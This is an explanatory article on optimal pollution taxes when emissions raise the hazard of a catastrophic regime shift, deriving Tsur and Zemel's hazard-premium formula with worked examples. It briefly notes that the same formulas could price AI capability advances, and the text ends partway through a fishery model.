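# Optimal emissions taxes when pollution raises the risk of catastrophe, and their application to AI

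## Pollution taxes when the harm is a sudden, lasting change

A Pigouvian tax, named after the English economist Arthur Pigou, is a tax on an activity equal to the harm it does to other people. It makes polluters take that harm into account. Most of the theory of such taxes deals with harm that grows smoothly, as when a little more smoke causes a little more illness. Since the 1970s economists have also studied pollution that raises the chance of an abrupt and lasting change for the worse, such as the loss of a coral reef or a jump to a hotter climate. In those models the optimal tax includes a *hazard premium*, a charge on each emission for the probability of catastrophe that it adds. The mathematics is not specific to smoke or carbon dioxide, so if each advance in the capability of AI systems raised the chance of an AI catastrophe, the same formulas would give the optimal tax on that advance.

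### The ordinary tax

Many pollutants build up, so the harm from a unit emitted today arrives over many years. A model by de Zeeuw and Zemel, in *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control*, has about the simplest form such a problem can take. Emissions at the rate $E$ bring a benefit of $\beta E - E^2/2$ per year, so one more unit of emissions is worth $\beta - E$. The stock of pollution $P$ grows with emissions and decays naturally at the rate $\alpha$:

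$$\dot P = E - \alpha P$$

The stock does damage of $\gamma P^2/2$ per year, so one more unit of stock adds a marginal damage of $\gamma P$ per year.

Of a unit emitted now, a fraction $e^{-\alpha s}$ is still there after $s$ years, and harm that far off counts for only $e^{-\rho s}$ of its size, where $\rho$ is the discount rate. The tax is the sum of all these later harms:

$$\tau(t) = \int_0^\infty \gamma P(t+s)\, e^{-(\rho+\alpha)s}\, ds$$

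If the stock stays constant, this comes to $\gamma P/(\rho+\alpha)$. With a discount rate of 3 percent, a decay rate of 2 percent and marginal damage of one dollar per ton per year, the tax is 20 dollars a ton. A firm facing this tax emits until the value to it of the last unit of emissions equals the tax.

A second way to derive the same tax matters more for what follows. Tsur and Zemel (2012), in *Dynamic and stochastic analysis of environmental and natural resources*, describe the *shadow price* of a resource stock as the most its owner would pay for one more unit. If $V(P)$ is the discounted welfare that the best policy can achieve starting from a stock of $P$, the shadow price is the slope of $V$. This slope is positive for fish or timber but negative for pollution, so the pollution tax is $-V'(P)$, the amount society would pay to be rid of one unit. (If welfare is measured in utility,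 dividing by the utility of an extra dollar of consumption converts the tax to money.) When damage is smooth and certain, this tax equals the present value of marginal damage.

### Where marginal damage runs out

*Regulating Environmental Threats* (Tsur and Zemel, 2006) models greenhouse gases that do no harm as they accumulate, except that they make a detrimental event more likely. Marginal damage is zero until the event occurs, so a regulator who used that figure for every year in the integral above would calculate a tax of zero. That tax would ignore the increase in risk from each ton of emissions, because a schedule of damage against pollution does not include the probability of the event.

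De Zeeuw and Zemel note that many pollution models assume smooth damage and so ignore the possibility of a sudden, lasting change. This assumption affects timing as well as the size of the tax. Palokangas (2025) argues in *Optimal Green Shift, R&D-Generated Growth, and the Risk of Environmental Disaster* that a government can respond to smooth damage as it rises, without special precautions, but must act on the risk of a sudden loss beforehand.

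Economists and ecologists call an abrupt, lasting change in how a system behaves a *regime shift*. *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts* (Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener, 2010) gives several examples: clear, nutrient-poor lakes become nutrient-rich, with different fish and worse water; grassland becomes woodland; and algae take over coral reefs. Reducing the pressure that caused the shift may not restore the old state, a property called hysteresis.

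The reef shows how a shift can be caused partly by people and partly by chance. Heavy fishing reduces the number of grazing fish, which makes it more likely that bleaching or another disturbance will tip the reef over to algae. The fishing fleet therefore affects how vulnerable the reef is, but it doesn't control when a disturbance happens. A model of such a system has to represent a shift that people can bring closer but whose date nobody can know.

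### Hazard rates

The standard device is the *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that the shift happens now, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is $h$, the chance of a shift in a short interval $\Delta$ is $h\Delta$, and the chance of getting through that interval is $1 - h\Delta$. To get through a long period the system has to get through every short interval in it, so the chances multiply. Polasky and colleagues let the intervals shrink to nothing, and the product becomes the *survival probability*:

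$$S(t) = e^{-H(t)}, \qquad H(t) = \int_0^t h(s)\, ds$$

$H$ is the *cumulative hazard*, the hazard rate added up over time. The probability that the shift has happened by time $t$ is $1 - e^{-H(t)}$.

If the hazard is a constant 1 percent a year, the cumulative hazard over 50 years is 0.5, and the probability of a shift is $1 - e^{-0.5}$, or 39 percent. The probability is less than 50 percent because the hazard applies only until the shift happens. Over a century, the probability rises to 63 percent. The average wait for a shift is one divided by the hazard rate, here 100 years. Polasky and colleagues suggest treating this wait as a measure of the system's resilience.

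The probability of a shift by a given date depends only on the total hazard up to that date. A hazard that rises steadily from zero to 2 percent in year 50 also adds up to 0.5, so it gives the same 39 percent probability. But the shift tends to come later in that case, so it matters less to anyone who discounts the future.

### Hazards that people can change

A hazard is *exogenous* if nothing people do affects it, and *endogenous* if it depends on their actions. Forestry has both. Lightning may set fire to a stand of trees however the owner manages it, but thinning the stand is believed to raise the risk of fire temporarily. Reed and Apaloo's *Evaluating the effects of risk on the economics of juvenile spacing* includes this added risk in its estimate of the value of thinning.

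Models of pollution usually assume that the hazard rate depends on the stock of pollution, $h = h(P)$, and does not fall as the stock grows. The *marginal hazard* $h'(P)$ is the rise in the hazard rate from one more unit of pollution. A numerical example in Tsur and Zemel (2015), *The management of fragile resources*, uses the straight line $h = 0.01P$, so the marginal hazard is 0.01 at every stock. With the example's other parameter values, an economy that spends nothing on abatement ends up with a stock of 20 and a hazard rate of 0.2, which means an average wait of five years before the catastrophe if time is measured in years. If it spends everything on abatement, the stock settles at 0.4 and the hazard rate at 0.004, and the average wait is 250 years. These values are illustrative, not estimates of any real danger, but they show how much policy can lower the hazard rate when it is endogenous.

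A hazard premium charges polluters for the marginal hazard, which is the amount each emission adds to the probability of the shift. This is zero if the hazard is exogenous. If the hazard is endogenous, every emission adds a little, but the individual polluter has no reason to care. In Tsur and Zemel's 2006 model, each household takes the total stock of pollution and its danger as given, since its own contribution is too small to notice and the risk falls on everyone.

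In their 2012 survey, Tsur and Zemel use "exogenous uncertainty" for events that involve real randomness, such as weather, and distinguish it from uncertainty due to ignorance of a fixed fact. The term can mislead, because an event that is exogenous in this sense can still have an endogenous hazard if pollution changes how likely the weather is to do the damage. When the uncertainty comes from ignorance of a fixed fact, such as the exact temperature at which an ice sheet gives way, the hazard vanishes once the pollution stock stops rising, and the resulting taxes are rather different.

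### The value before and after the shift

The added probability matters more when the shift would destroy more. Let $V_1(P)$ be the value before the shift and $V_2(P)$ the value after it, assuming people act optimally in each regime. The shift causes a loss of $V_1 - V_2$, so the expected loss over a short time $dt$ is $h(P)\,(V_1 - V_2)\,dt$.

Modellers define $V_2$, the value after the event, in different ways. De Zeeuw and Zemel let the damage coefficient $\gamma$ jump permanently to a higher level, so that pollution does more harm. Tsur and Zemel (2006) also allow for recurring events that each destroy part of the capital stock, and $V_2$ is then the value of the same economy with less capital. In the most extreme case, the *doomsday event*, $V_2$ is zero. The modeller chooses where zero lies on the scale. In one of the examples from 2015, people live on after the event with a small income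 for essential consumption, and the utility of that income is set at zero.

Calculating the loss from the shift requires $V_2$, so the problem is solved backwards. One first solves the problem after the shift, which contains no further uncertainty in the simplest models, and then uses that solution to solve the problem before it.

### From a random date to a higher discount rate

The problem before the shift still looks awkward, because it ends on a random date. Suppose that the shift comes at time $T$. Welfare is then the discounted utility up to $T$, plus the value of the new regime from $T$ onwards:

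$$\int_0^T u(t)\, e^{-\rho t}\, dt + e^{-\rho T}\, V_2(P(T))$$

Here $u(t)$ is utility at time $t$ while the old regime lasts. The planner chooses the policy that maximizes the expected value of this sum. Three steps remove the random date from the problem. De Zeeuw and Zemel give the shortest version of the argument and credit the method to Kamien and Schwartz's work on machines.

First, look at the utility of a single moment $t$. People enjoy it only if the shift has not yet come, and the probability of that is $S(t)$. So the first term has the expected value

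$$\int_0^\infty u(t)\, S(t)\, e^{-\rho t}\, dt$$

The integral now runs to infinity, and the survival probability does the work that the end date did before.

Next, the shift comes in a short interval around $t$ with probability $h(t)\,S(t)\,dt$: the system has to survive until $t$ and then fail. When that happens, the planner receives $V_2(P(t))$. The second term therefore has the expected value

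$$\int_0^\infty h(t)\, S(t)\, e^{-\rho t}\, V_2(P(t))\, dt$$

Finally, add the two and write $S(t)$ as $e^{-H(t)}$:

$$\int_0^\infty \left[\,u(t) + h(t)\,V_2(P(t))\,\right] e^{-\rho t - H(t)}\, dt$$

No random variable is left. The exponent grows at the *effective discount rate* $\rho + h$, which is the ordinary discount rate plus the hazard rate. Polasky and colleagues compare this to the way a person at greater risk of dying gives less weight to later years. The extra term $h V_2$ accounts for the value that remains after the shift.

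If utility is 1 per year forever and the discount rate is 3 percent, the future is worth $1/0.03$, or about 33.3, without any risk. A 1 percent annual hazard of doomsday lowers that to $1/0.04$, or 25. If the shift only halves utility, the value afterwards is 16.7. The bracket in the integral becomes $1 + 0.01 \times 16.7$, and dividing by 0.04 gives a value of 29.2 before the shift. If the shift came today, the loss would be $29.2 - 16.7$, or 12.5.

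The result is a plan that applies until the shift happens. The planner doesn't need to revise it before then, because the only new information is that the shift has not happened yet, and a planner who reaches a given stock in year 30 faces the same problem as one who starts with that stock today. Once the shift happens, the planner switches to the best policy for the new regime.

If the hazard is endogenous, the planner must track the cumulative hazard $H$ as well as the stock $P$, with $\dot H = h(P)$, and today's emissions affect the rate at which the planner discounts everything later. In *Endogenous Discounting and Climate Policy*, Tsur and Zemel describe the resulting social discount rate as higher and dependent on climate policy. The higher rate favors polluting now, but the planner can lower the rate by cutting emissions, so the net effect on current emissions can go either way. The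 shadow price reflects both effects because it is still the slope of $V_1$, the value before the shift, which now accounts for the endogenous hazard.

The conversion is exact, but it assumes that the function $h(P)$ is known. Polasky and colleagues point out that a hazard-rate model of this kind does not let people learn, by experience or by experiment, how dangerous the system is. Treating $h(P)$ as known may be tolerable for a fishery when there is a long record of collapses elsewhere, but it is a much larger assumption when the shift has never happened.

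### From machines to pollution

The method began with *Optimal Maintenance and Sale Age for a Machine Subject to Failure* (Kamien and Schwartz, 1971), which studied a machine whose output keeps its value but whose natural probability of failure rises with age. The owner can pay for maintenance, which lowers that probability, and can sell the machine as long as it works. A failed machine is junk. The paper was new in separating the natural failure rate from the actual one, which depends on the maintenance the owner chooses. The actual rate is therefore an endogenous hazard, and in a pollution model abatement plays the role of maintenance.

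Kamien and Schwartz treated the probability of failure as a quantity that evolves over time, like a stock, and solved the problem without randomness. Bensoussan and Sethi (2007), in *The Machine Maintenance and Sale Age Model of Kamien and Schwartz Revisited*, modelled the failures as explicitly random. They found that, while the machine is running, the best maintenance and sale date are the same as in the original solution.

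*Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects* (Cropper, 1976) introduced catastrophe into environmental economics, defining it as an unforeseen event that reduces society's consumption to zero. In one version the loss is temporary, as with radioactive pollution from a nuclear power plant. In the other it is irreversible and amounts to cutting off the planning horizon, as when a society accidentally uses up a resource for which it has no substitute.

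William Reed, a mathematician, then generalized the technique for handling a random date. During the 1980s he applied it to forests that may burn and fisheries that may collapse. The technique makes the problem deterministic, so it can be solved with the maximum principle, a standard method for finding the best path over time. *The Conservation and Exploitation of Vulnerable Resources*, by Reed and Echavarría Heras, states the principle for a collapse whose probability may depend on the state of the resource, what the manager is currently doing to it, and time.

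Clarke and Reed (1994), in *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse*, modeled the risk of an irreversible catastrophe as a nondecreasing function of a pollutant's concentration, and worked out how a society should trade consumption against that risk in the long run. They sought qualitative results about good management. Tsur and Zemel (2006) derived a tax by comparing the planner's solution with the outcome of a market in which nobody is responsible for the risk. The gap between the two is the shadow cost of the danger, and they charge it to the emitter.

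## How the hazard premium is derived

In *Regulating Environmental Threats* (working paper 2006, journal version 2008), Tsur and Zemel derive the hazard premium by solving the same model economy twice, once as a competitive market and once as a planner would run it. They write the pollution stock as $Q$ and its decay rate as $\delta$, instead of the $P$ and $\alpha$ used above.

### A market with hazardous and clean energy

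Firms in the model make a single good from capital, labor and energy. The energy can come from a hazardous source, such as fossil fuel, or an equally useful clean one, such as solar power. Clean energy costs $p_2$ per unit, however much is used. The marginal cost of hazardous energy, $Z'(X_1)$, starts below $p_2$ and rises with the amount used, $X_1$, because producers turn to more expensive deposits. Firms therefore buy hazardous energy until its marginal cost reaches $p_2$ and get the rest from the clean source.

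Using hazardous energy causes emissions of $e(X_1)$, which add to the stock:

$$\dot Q = e(X_1) - \delta Q$$

The stock matters only because it raises the hazard rate $h(Q)$.

Households own the capital and the energy companies, and they choose how much to consume and save. They know the hazard rate $h(Q)$, so they discount the future at the effective rate $\rho + h(Q)$. In the steady state for a doomsday event, they save until the return on capital equals that rate. The market therefore does respond to the hazard, because people save less when they are less likely to survive to use their savings.

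Nobody in this market responds to the marginal hazard. Households take the danger as given because each one's effect on it is negligible. Firms maximize their profit at each moment. Economists call such a danger a *public bad*, because nobody can opt out of it and one person's exposure does not reduce anyone else's.

### From the shadow price to the tax

The planner maximizes the same expected utility as the households but, unlike them, accounts for how hazardous energy adds to the pollution stock and how that stock raises the hazard rate. This requires shadow prices for capital, the pollution stock and the cumulative hazard.

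The shadow price of the cumulative hazard is the simplest. Adding a small amount $\epsilon$ to the cumulative hazard reduces the probability of survival by the fraction $\epsilon$. If the event is doomsday, society therefore loses $\epsilon V$, where $V$ is the value it could still expect before the shift.

To get from there to the price of the pollution stock, suppose that the economy is in a steady state and someone emits one extra unit. After $s$ years, a fraction $e^{-\delta s}$ of it is left, and it raises the hazard rate at that time by $h'(Q)\,e^{-\delta s}$. If the catastrophe happens then, society loses $V$. The planner discounts this loss at the effective rate, which gives it a weight of $e^{-(\rho+h)s}$. Adding up over all later years, and dividing by the marginal utility of consumption $u'(c)$ to convert utility into goods, gives the tax:

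$$\beta = \frac{1}{u'(c)}\int_0^\infty h'(Q)\,V\,e^{-(\rho+h+\delta)s}\,ds = \frac{h'(Q)\,V}{u'(c)\,[\rho+h(Q)+\delta]}$$

In a steady state, society enjoys utility of $u(c)$ every year and discounts it at the effective rate, so $V = u(c)/[\rho+h(Q)]$. Substituting this into the tax gives Tsur and Zemel's formula:

$$\beta = \frac{u(c)\,h'(Q)}{u'(c)\,[\rho+h(Q)]\,[\rho+h(Q)+\delta]}$$

If some value remains after the shift, the marginal hazard multiplies only the part that society loses.

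A tax at this rate brings about the planner's outcome. It raises the marginal cost of hazardous energy to $Z'(X_1) + \beta e'(X_1)$, and firms use hazardous energy until this sum equals $p_2$, which is also the planner's rule. The tax reduces the energy companies' profits, but the government returns the revenue to households in lump sums. Since households own the companies, they get back exactly what they lost, and their budget is the same as the planner's.

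Once firms make the right choice of energy, households choose the right amounts of saving and consumption, because for a given path of the stock their condition for saving is the same as the planner's. Only the firms' choice of energy needs correcting, so one tax is enough. The proof assumes that each problem has only one solution. The refund has to be a lump sum, because a refund that rose with each firm's emissions would cancel the incentive to cut them.

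Outside a steady state, the optimal tax changes over time, and the government needs to know the whole path of $\beta$ to set it. Calculating that path requires numerical methods except in simple cases.

### Reading the formula

The formula is easier to interpret as a product of three factors:

$$\beta = \underbrace{\frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,[\rho+h(Q)]}}_{\text{value of survival}} \times \underbrace{h'(Q)}_{\text{marginal hazard}} \times \underbrace{\frac{1}{\rho+h(Q)+\delta}}_{\text{effective years}}$$

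The value of survival is what the future is worth today, measured in goods. Multiplying it by the marginal hazard gives the expected loss per year from one more unit of stock. The last factor is the number of years that unit counts for, after allowing for decay, discounting and the chance that the catastrophe comes first. The ordinary tax on smooth damage is marginal damage divided by the sum of the discount rate and the decay rate. The hazard premium has the same form, with the expected annual loss in place of marginal damage and the effective discount rate in place of the ordinary one.

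*Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?* (Bommier, Lanz and Zuber, 2013), a study of climate policy under a risk of collapse, also includes the value of survival. It defines a "social value of catastrophic risk reduction" as the rate at which society would trade consumption for a lower hazard rate. With standard preferences, this value reduces to the same expression in a steady state. The paper compares it to the value of a statistical life, economists' measure of what individuals will pay for a lower risk of death.

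### A numerical example

Tsur and Zemel illustrate the tax with a discount rate of 0.5 percent a year, a decay rate of 0.6 percent, and this hazard function:

$$h(Q) = 0.01\,(1 - e^{-0.01Q})$$

The hazard rate thus rises with the stock but can never exceed 1 percent a year. At the optimum the stock is 1.0185 and consumption is 1.883. The paper scales utility so that $u(c)/u'(c)$ is also 1.883 at that point. The three factors are then as follows:

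- The hazard rate is 0.000101, so the effective discount rate is 0.005101, and the value of survival is $1.883/0.005101$, or about 369.
- The marginal hazard is $0.0001 \times e^{-0.010185}$, or about 0.000099.
- The effective number of years is $1/(0.005101+0.006)$, or about 90.

Their product is 3.29 units of consumption per unit of emissions. At this rate, the tax makes up 77 percent of the total cost of hazardous energy. The market outcome, where the tax is zero, looks very different:

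| Steady state | Market | Optimal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous energy | 1.50 | 0.35 | −77% |
| Clean energy | 0.43 | 1.81 | +324% |
| Pollution stock | 18.75 | 1.02 | −95% |
| Hazard rate per year | 0.0017 | 0.0001 | −94% |
| Capital | 71.8 | 105.9 | +47% |
| Consumption | 1.75 | 1.88 | +7% |
| Discounted welfare | 260.9 | 371.2 | +42% |

The cumulative probability of the catastrophe reaches about 64 percent after 600 years in the market economy, but only after 10,000 years under the optimal policy.

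Consumption rises even though the economy has to use more expensive energy, because households save more. With a lower hazard rate, they discount the future less, so they build up more capital, and the extra output more than covers the cost of the clean energy.

Most of the 42 percent rise in welfare comes from survival. Utility per year rises by only 8 percent, but the effective discount rate falls from 0.0067 to 0.0051, which alone makes a constant stream of utility worth 32 percent more.

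The comparison leaves out the transition from one steady state to the other. Households would have to consume less for a while to build up the extra capital. The pollution would also clear slowly, with half of any unit still there after 116 years. An economy that introduced the tax after reaching the market's steady state would therefore gain less than 42 percent.

Tsur and Zemel took the discount rate and one parameter of the utility function from ranges in earlier work, but they did not fit the hazard function to any actual threat, so these numbers do not estimate a real danger. The tax is also very sensitive to the discount rate. At a rate of 3 percent, with everything else in the formula fixed, it would be 0.17 instead of 3.29.

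### Why more danger can mean a lower tax

The premium is zero for an exogenous hazard, however great the danger, but it can also be small when pollution causes all of the danger. In the example above, the hazard rate levels off as it approaches 1 percent, so extra emissions add less and less to it. If the pollution stock were 300, far more than this economy would ever accumulate, the hazard rate would be 0.95 percent a year, more than 90 times as high as at the optimum. With consumption unchanged, the formula would give a tax of only 0.03, mostly because another unit of pollution would barely raise the hazard rate.

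A background hazard, meaning a danger unrelated to pollution, also reduces the tax. If such a danger has a 1 percent chance of ending the world each year, the effective discount rate rises from about 0.5 to 1.5 percent, while the marginal hazard of pollution stays the same. The value of survival falls from 369 to 125 because society can expect a shorter future. The effective number of years falls from 90 to 47 because the world is more likely to end before the pollution does any harm. If nothing else changes, the tax falls from 3.29 to about 0.58.

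In the full model, households would also save less, consumption would fall, and the use of hazardous energy would rise, all of which would lower the tax further. But the tax falls so steeply partly because the example's discount rate is so low. If people already discounted at 3 percent a year, another 1 percent of hazard would cut the tax by about 41 percent instead of 82.

This effect depends on the background event being the end of the world. Tsur and Zemel (2016), in *Coping with multiple catastrophic threats*, extend work by the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck on several catastrophes that threaten society at once. In this model, people survive each catastrophe, but every unit of consumption is worth less to them from then on, and the same catastrophe can strike again. Utility is $-1/c$, so it is always negative, and each event multiplies it by a factor $\varphi$ greater than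 one. In a steady state with threats $i = 1, 2, \ldots$, the value is

$$W = \frac{-1}{c\,\left[\rho - \sum_i h_i(\varphi_i - 1)\right]}$$

The threats now reduce the term in brackets, so a constant background threat that would impoverish society works like a lower discount rate. It makes reducing the other threats more valuable because it makes future people poorer, and with this utility function, losing a given share of consumption hurts poor people more than rich people. In this model, such a threat therefore strengthens the case for a tax. A doomsday hazard would add to the term in brackets and weaken that case.

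### What survival is worth

In most economic models, adding a constant to the utility function doesn't change the optimal policy. If every year of life is worth 5 more units of utility, the best plan for saving and spending stays the same, since people get the extra 5 units whatever they do. When the hazard is endogenous, policy affects how many years people live, and so how many times they get those 5 units. Tsur and Zemel point out that the optimal policy in their model therefore depends on the constant, although multiplying utility by a positive number still makes no difference.

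The utility function in their example is approximately

$$u(c) = 3.787 - \frac{3.565}{c}$$

At the optimal level of consumption, utility is 1.89. Dropping the constant 3.787 would be harmless in a model without catastrophes, but here it would change utility to −1.89 and the tax to −3.29. The government would then pay people to emit, because life would be worse than nothing and a catastrophe would be an improvement. Raising the constant by 1.89 instead would double the original tax.

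Modelers cannot infer the constant from how people trade consumption this year against consumption next year. They have to base it on something else, such as what people pay to lower their own risk of death or a judgment about how bad the catastrophe would be.

Bommier and colleagues take the second course, setting utility to zero at the level of consumption after a collapse. They try several such levels in simulations based on a version of William Nordhaus's climate-economy model. Lowering consumption after the collapse from about 1,000 dollars a year to 500 has a fairly small effect on the optimal path. Lowering it to 10 dollars, which they associate with human extinction, makes the optimal cuts in emissions much more drastic, about the same as keeping 1,000 dollars and multiplying the hazard from pollution by 100. The effects differ this much because the curvature of their utility function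 makes the loss of utility around 160 times as large at 10 dollars as at 1,000, but only about twice as large at 500.

They also question how the standard model adds up utility over time. A planner who maximizes expected discounted utility is neutral toward risk in total discounted utility, and so accepts a chance of very early collapse if a large enough chance of a very late one makes up for it. Bommier and colleagues compare this planner with one who is averse to that risk and therefore gives extra weight to avoiding an early end. The second planner's utility function combines the years by multiplying instead of adding.

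If consumption and the hazard rate are constant, both planners can have the same discount rate, in which case they save the same amount. But the risk-averse planner values reducing the hazard $1 + \theta/\mu$ times as much as the standard planner does, where $\theta$ is the standard planner's rate of pure time preference (the $\rho$ of the tax formula) and $\mu$ is the hazard rate. If $\theta$ is 1.5 percent and $\mu$ is 0.1 percent, the factor is 16. In the simulations, switching from the standard planner to the risk-averse one had about the same effect on policy as a hundredfold increase in the hazard.

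This gap nearly closes when the rate of pure time preference is 0.1 percent, and the standard planner's policy moves toward the risk-averse planner's. The choice between planners therefore matters less to someone who cares almost equally about all generations, but it matters a great deal to everyone else. Market interest rates cannot settle the choice because both planners can be consistent with the same rates.

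### Economic growth and the end of emissions

In *Regulating Environmental Threats*, the economy does not grow, and the tax reduces emissions without ending them. Tsur and Zemel add growth in *Endogenous Discounting and Climate Policy* and find that, under the optimal policy, the economy stops using hazardous energy altogether at some finite date. The stock then decays, and the hazard rate falls to zero in the long run.

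In the unregulated market, the use of hazardous energy rises until its marginal cost equals the price of clean energy. After that, the additional energy for growth comes from the clean source, so the hazard rate stays at the highest level the market can produce. The optimal policy instead brings emissions to the bottom of their possible range in the long run.

This is because growth raises the benefit of safety but not its cost. The most that hazardous energy can save the economy per year is $p_2 \bar{X}_1 - Z(\bar{X}_1)$, where $\bar{X}_1$ is the amount the market would use. In the earlier example, this is 0.11, or about 6 percent of consumption. If the economy becomes ten times as large, the saving is still 0.11, which is then less than 1 percent of consumption. Tsur and Zemel make the same point in their 2012 survey, noting that a richer society has more to lose from a catastrophe and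 can more easily afford the clean substitute.

The tax grows at the rate $\eta g$, where $g$ is the growth rate of the economy and $\eta$ measures how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer. If $\eta$ is 2, someone with twice the consumption gets only a quarter as much utility from another dollar. The model assumes that $\eta$ is greater than one, so utility approaches a ceiling as consumption grows, and the utility at stake in a catastrophe becomes roughly constant. The utility of an extra dollar keeps falling at the rate $\eta g$, so the number of dollars worth giving up to avoid the catastrophe rises at that rate. With growth of 2 percent and $\eta$ equal to 2, the tax rises by 4 percent a year and doubles about every 17 years. Eventually the tax makes even the cheapest hazardous fuel more expensive than clean energy.

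In Tsur and Zemel's model, higher values of $g$ and $\eta$ make the hazard tax grow faster and bring forward the end of emissions. Growth usually has the opposite effect in debates about climate policy. The ordinary social discount rate is $\rho + \eta g$, so future damage counts for less today when $g$ and $\eta$ are higher, which is a common argument for cutting emissions gradually.

### Which assumptions drive the growth result

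Tsur and Zemel write that their strong result depends heavily on the model's structure, particularly its assumptions that the price of clean energy is constant and that policy does not affect growth. They call for extensions of the model to test the result. Some of the assumptions can be tested with the formulas already given.

**The size of the catastrophe.** In the model, a catastrophe reduces consumption to the same level however rich society was before. Consumption then grows again. *Climate change policy in a growing economy under catastrophic risks* (Tsur and Zemel, 2007), an earlier version of the paper, assumes instead that consumption stays at the lower level forever, and gets the same result. It also shows that $\eta$ does not have to be greater than one. If $\eta$ is less than one, the tax grows at the rate $g$.

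Both versions assume that richer societies lose a larger share of their consumption. If the catastrophe instead always takes the same share, say half, the loss of utility shrinks as people get richer, but more slowly than the utility of an extra dollar, so the tax grows at the rate $g$. With growth of 2 percent, it doubles every 35 years instead of every 17. Emissions still end, but later. This result would not hold if the loss stopped growing in money terms, for example because rich societies became much better at protecting themselves.

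**The price of clean energy.** Emissions end when the tax on the first unit of hazardous energy exceeds its cost advantage over clean energy. This advantage is fixed in the model. If clean energy became steadily more expensive, so that the advantage grew as fast as the tax, the economy might never stop using hazardous energy. Improvements in clean technology would make emissions end sooner.

**The marginal hazard at low levels of pollution.** The model assumes that each additional unit of pollution raises the hazard rate by at least some positive minimum, however small the stock. If pollution below some level posed no danger, the economy would only need to bring the stock down to that level and could then keep emitting enough to replace what decays. The case for zero emissions also weakens if catastrophe occurs when the stock crosses an unknown threshold, as in Tsur and Zemel (1996), because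 the hazard then disappears as soon as the stock stops rising.

**The emissions from the first unit of energy.** The growth model assumes that each unit of hazardous energy adds at least some minimum amount of emissions. The numerical example from *Regulating Environmental Threats* does not meet this condition. Its emissions are proportional to the square of energy use, so the very first bit of hazardous energy causes almost none. With that example's cost functions, the use of hazardous energy under a tax of $\beta$ is

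$$X_1 = \frac{1.5}{1+\beta}$$

A tax of 3.29 gives emissions of 0.35, as in the table. A tax of 100 would give 0.015, which is 1 percent of the market level. Emissions would then keep falling as the tax rose but never reach zero. The prediction that emissions approach zero is therefore more robust than the prediction that they end on a particular date.

In the growth model, the hazard rate is zero when there is no pollution. Adding a constant background hazard of doomsday would lower the tax at every date but would not change its growth rate, so emissions would end later. If the background hazard cut the tax from 3.29 to 0.58 and the tax grew at 4 percent a year, it would take about 43 years to return to 3.29.

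Growth makes the end of emissions inevitable in this model, but ending them can also be optimal in a stationary economy. Tsur and Zemel prove that in the 2016 model of repeated catastrophes, which has no growth, the best long-run policy may be full abatement, partial abatement or none. A higher discount rate or faster natural decay favors less abatement, while a more damaging catastrophe or a higher marginal hazard favors more.

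Under their conditions, partial abatement can be optimal over only a narrow range of hazard rates. Suppose the discount rate is 3 percent, the decay rate is 2 percent, eliminating all emissions would cost 10 percent of income, and each catastrophe makes consumption worth 20 percent less. The best long-run policy is then to ignore pollution if, unabated, it would eventually bring the hazard rate to less than about 2.2 percent a year, and to eliminate emissions if it would bring the rate to 3.3 percent or more.

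## When a threat of collapse calls for more caution, and when for less

In Tsur and Zemel's model, the optimal tax corrects a market that faces the same danger as the planner. Whether a society under threat should pollute less than one that faces no threat is a separate question, and sometimes it should not. A danger of collapse raises the effective discount rate, which favors using up clean air now, but the chance to reduce the danger favors caution. Early models of collapse, such as Reed's, did not settle which effect is stronger. Polasky and colleagues showed that the answer depends on what the regime shift does and on whether people can change its probability.

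### A fishery with no threat

Their example is a manager who owns a stock of fish $s$ and makes a fixed profit of $p$ on each unit caught. The stock grows by $G(s)$ a year, minus the catch. The model also fits pollution if the stock is clean air and each emission uses up some of it.

If the manager leaves one more unit in the water, the stock grows by an extra $G'(s)$ a year. The cost is the interest that the profit from selling it would have earned, at the discount rate $\rho$. The best stock balances the two, a condition that economists call the golden rule:

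$$G'(s) = \rho$$

Since the profit per unit never changes, the manager gains nothing by spreading out the catch. The manager stops fishing if the stock is below its best level, and catches and sells the excess at once if it is above. Once the stock reaches that level, the manager catches only each year's growth.

Suppose growth is $s(1-s)$, where $s$ is the stock as a share of the most the sea can hold. One more unit of stock then adds $1-2s$ to growth. With a discount rate of 5 percent, the best stock is 0.475, and the yearly catch is 0.249. The largest catch the sea could sustain is 0.25, at a stock of 0.5.

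### The golden rule under threat

Now suppose that a regime shift occurs at hazard rate $h(s)$, which either stays fixed or falls as the stock $s$ rises, because the stock here is beneficial rather than a pollutant. The marginal hazard $h'(s)$ is therefore zero or negative. As before, $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the values before and after the shift.

The threat changes the return on an extra unit left in the water in two ways. If the shift comes, that unit is worth $V_2'(s)$ instead of $p$, so the manager expects to lose $h(s)\,[p - V_2'(s)]$ a year on it. But the extra unit may also make the shift less likely, which saves $-h'(s)\,(V_1 - V_2)$ a year. Adding both to the golden rule and dividing by $p$ gives:

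$$G'(s) = \rho + h(s)\left[1 - \frac{V_2'(s)}{p}\right] + h'(s)\,\frac{V_1(s)-V_2(s)}{p}$$

The right-hand side is the return that the last unit of stock must earn. Growth from an extra unit falls as the stock gets larger, so a higher required return means a smaller stock. The middle term represents impatience and raises the required return if the shift would make the stock less valuable. The last term represents prevention and lowers the required return. It is the marginal hazard multiplied by the loss, the same product that determines the hazard premium.

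### A shift that destroys the stock

If the shift wipes out the fish, both $V_2$ and $V_2'$ are zero. With a fixed hazard, the prevention term also disappears, which leaves

$$G'(s) = \rho + h$$

A 5 percent hazard raises the required return from 5 to 10 percent, and the best stock falls from 0.475 to 0.45. The manager sells the difference immediately. After that, the yearly catch is 0.2475, slightly smaller than before.

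The manager uses up a doomed asset faster because they lose any fish still in the water when the collapse comes but keep the profit from fish already sold. Similarly, a forest owner who cannot prevent fires has reason to cut timber earlier. *Stochastic growth and regime shift risk in renewable resource management* (Nkuiya and Diekert, 2023) also applies the idea to non-biological collapses, such as an oil spill that ruins the market for the fish or a political ban on fishing, since the manager loses access to the stock in those cases too.

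If the hazard falls as the stock rises, prevention matters too:

$$G'(s) = \rho + h(s) + \frac{h'(s)\,G(s)}{\rho+h(s)}$$

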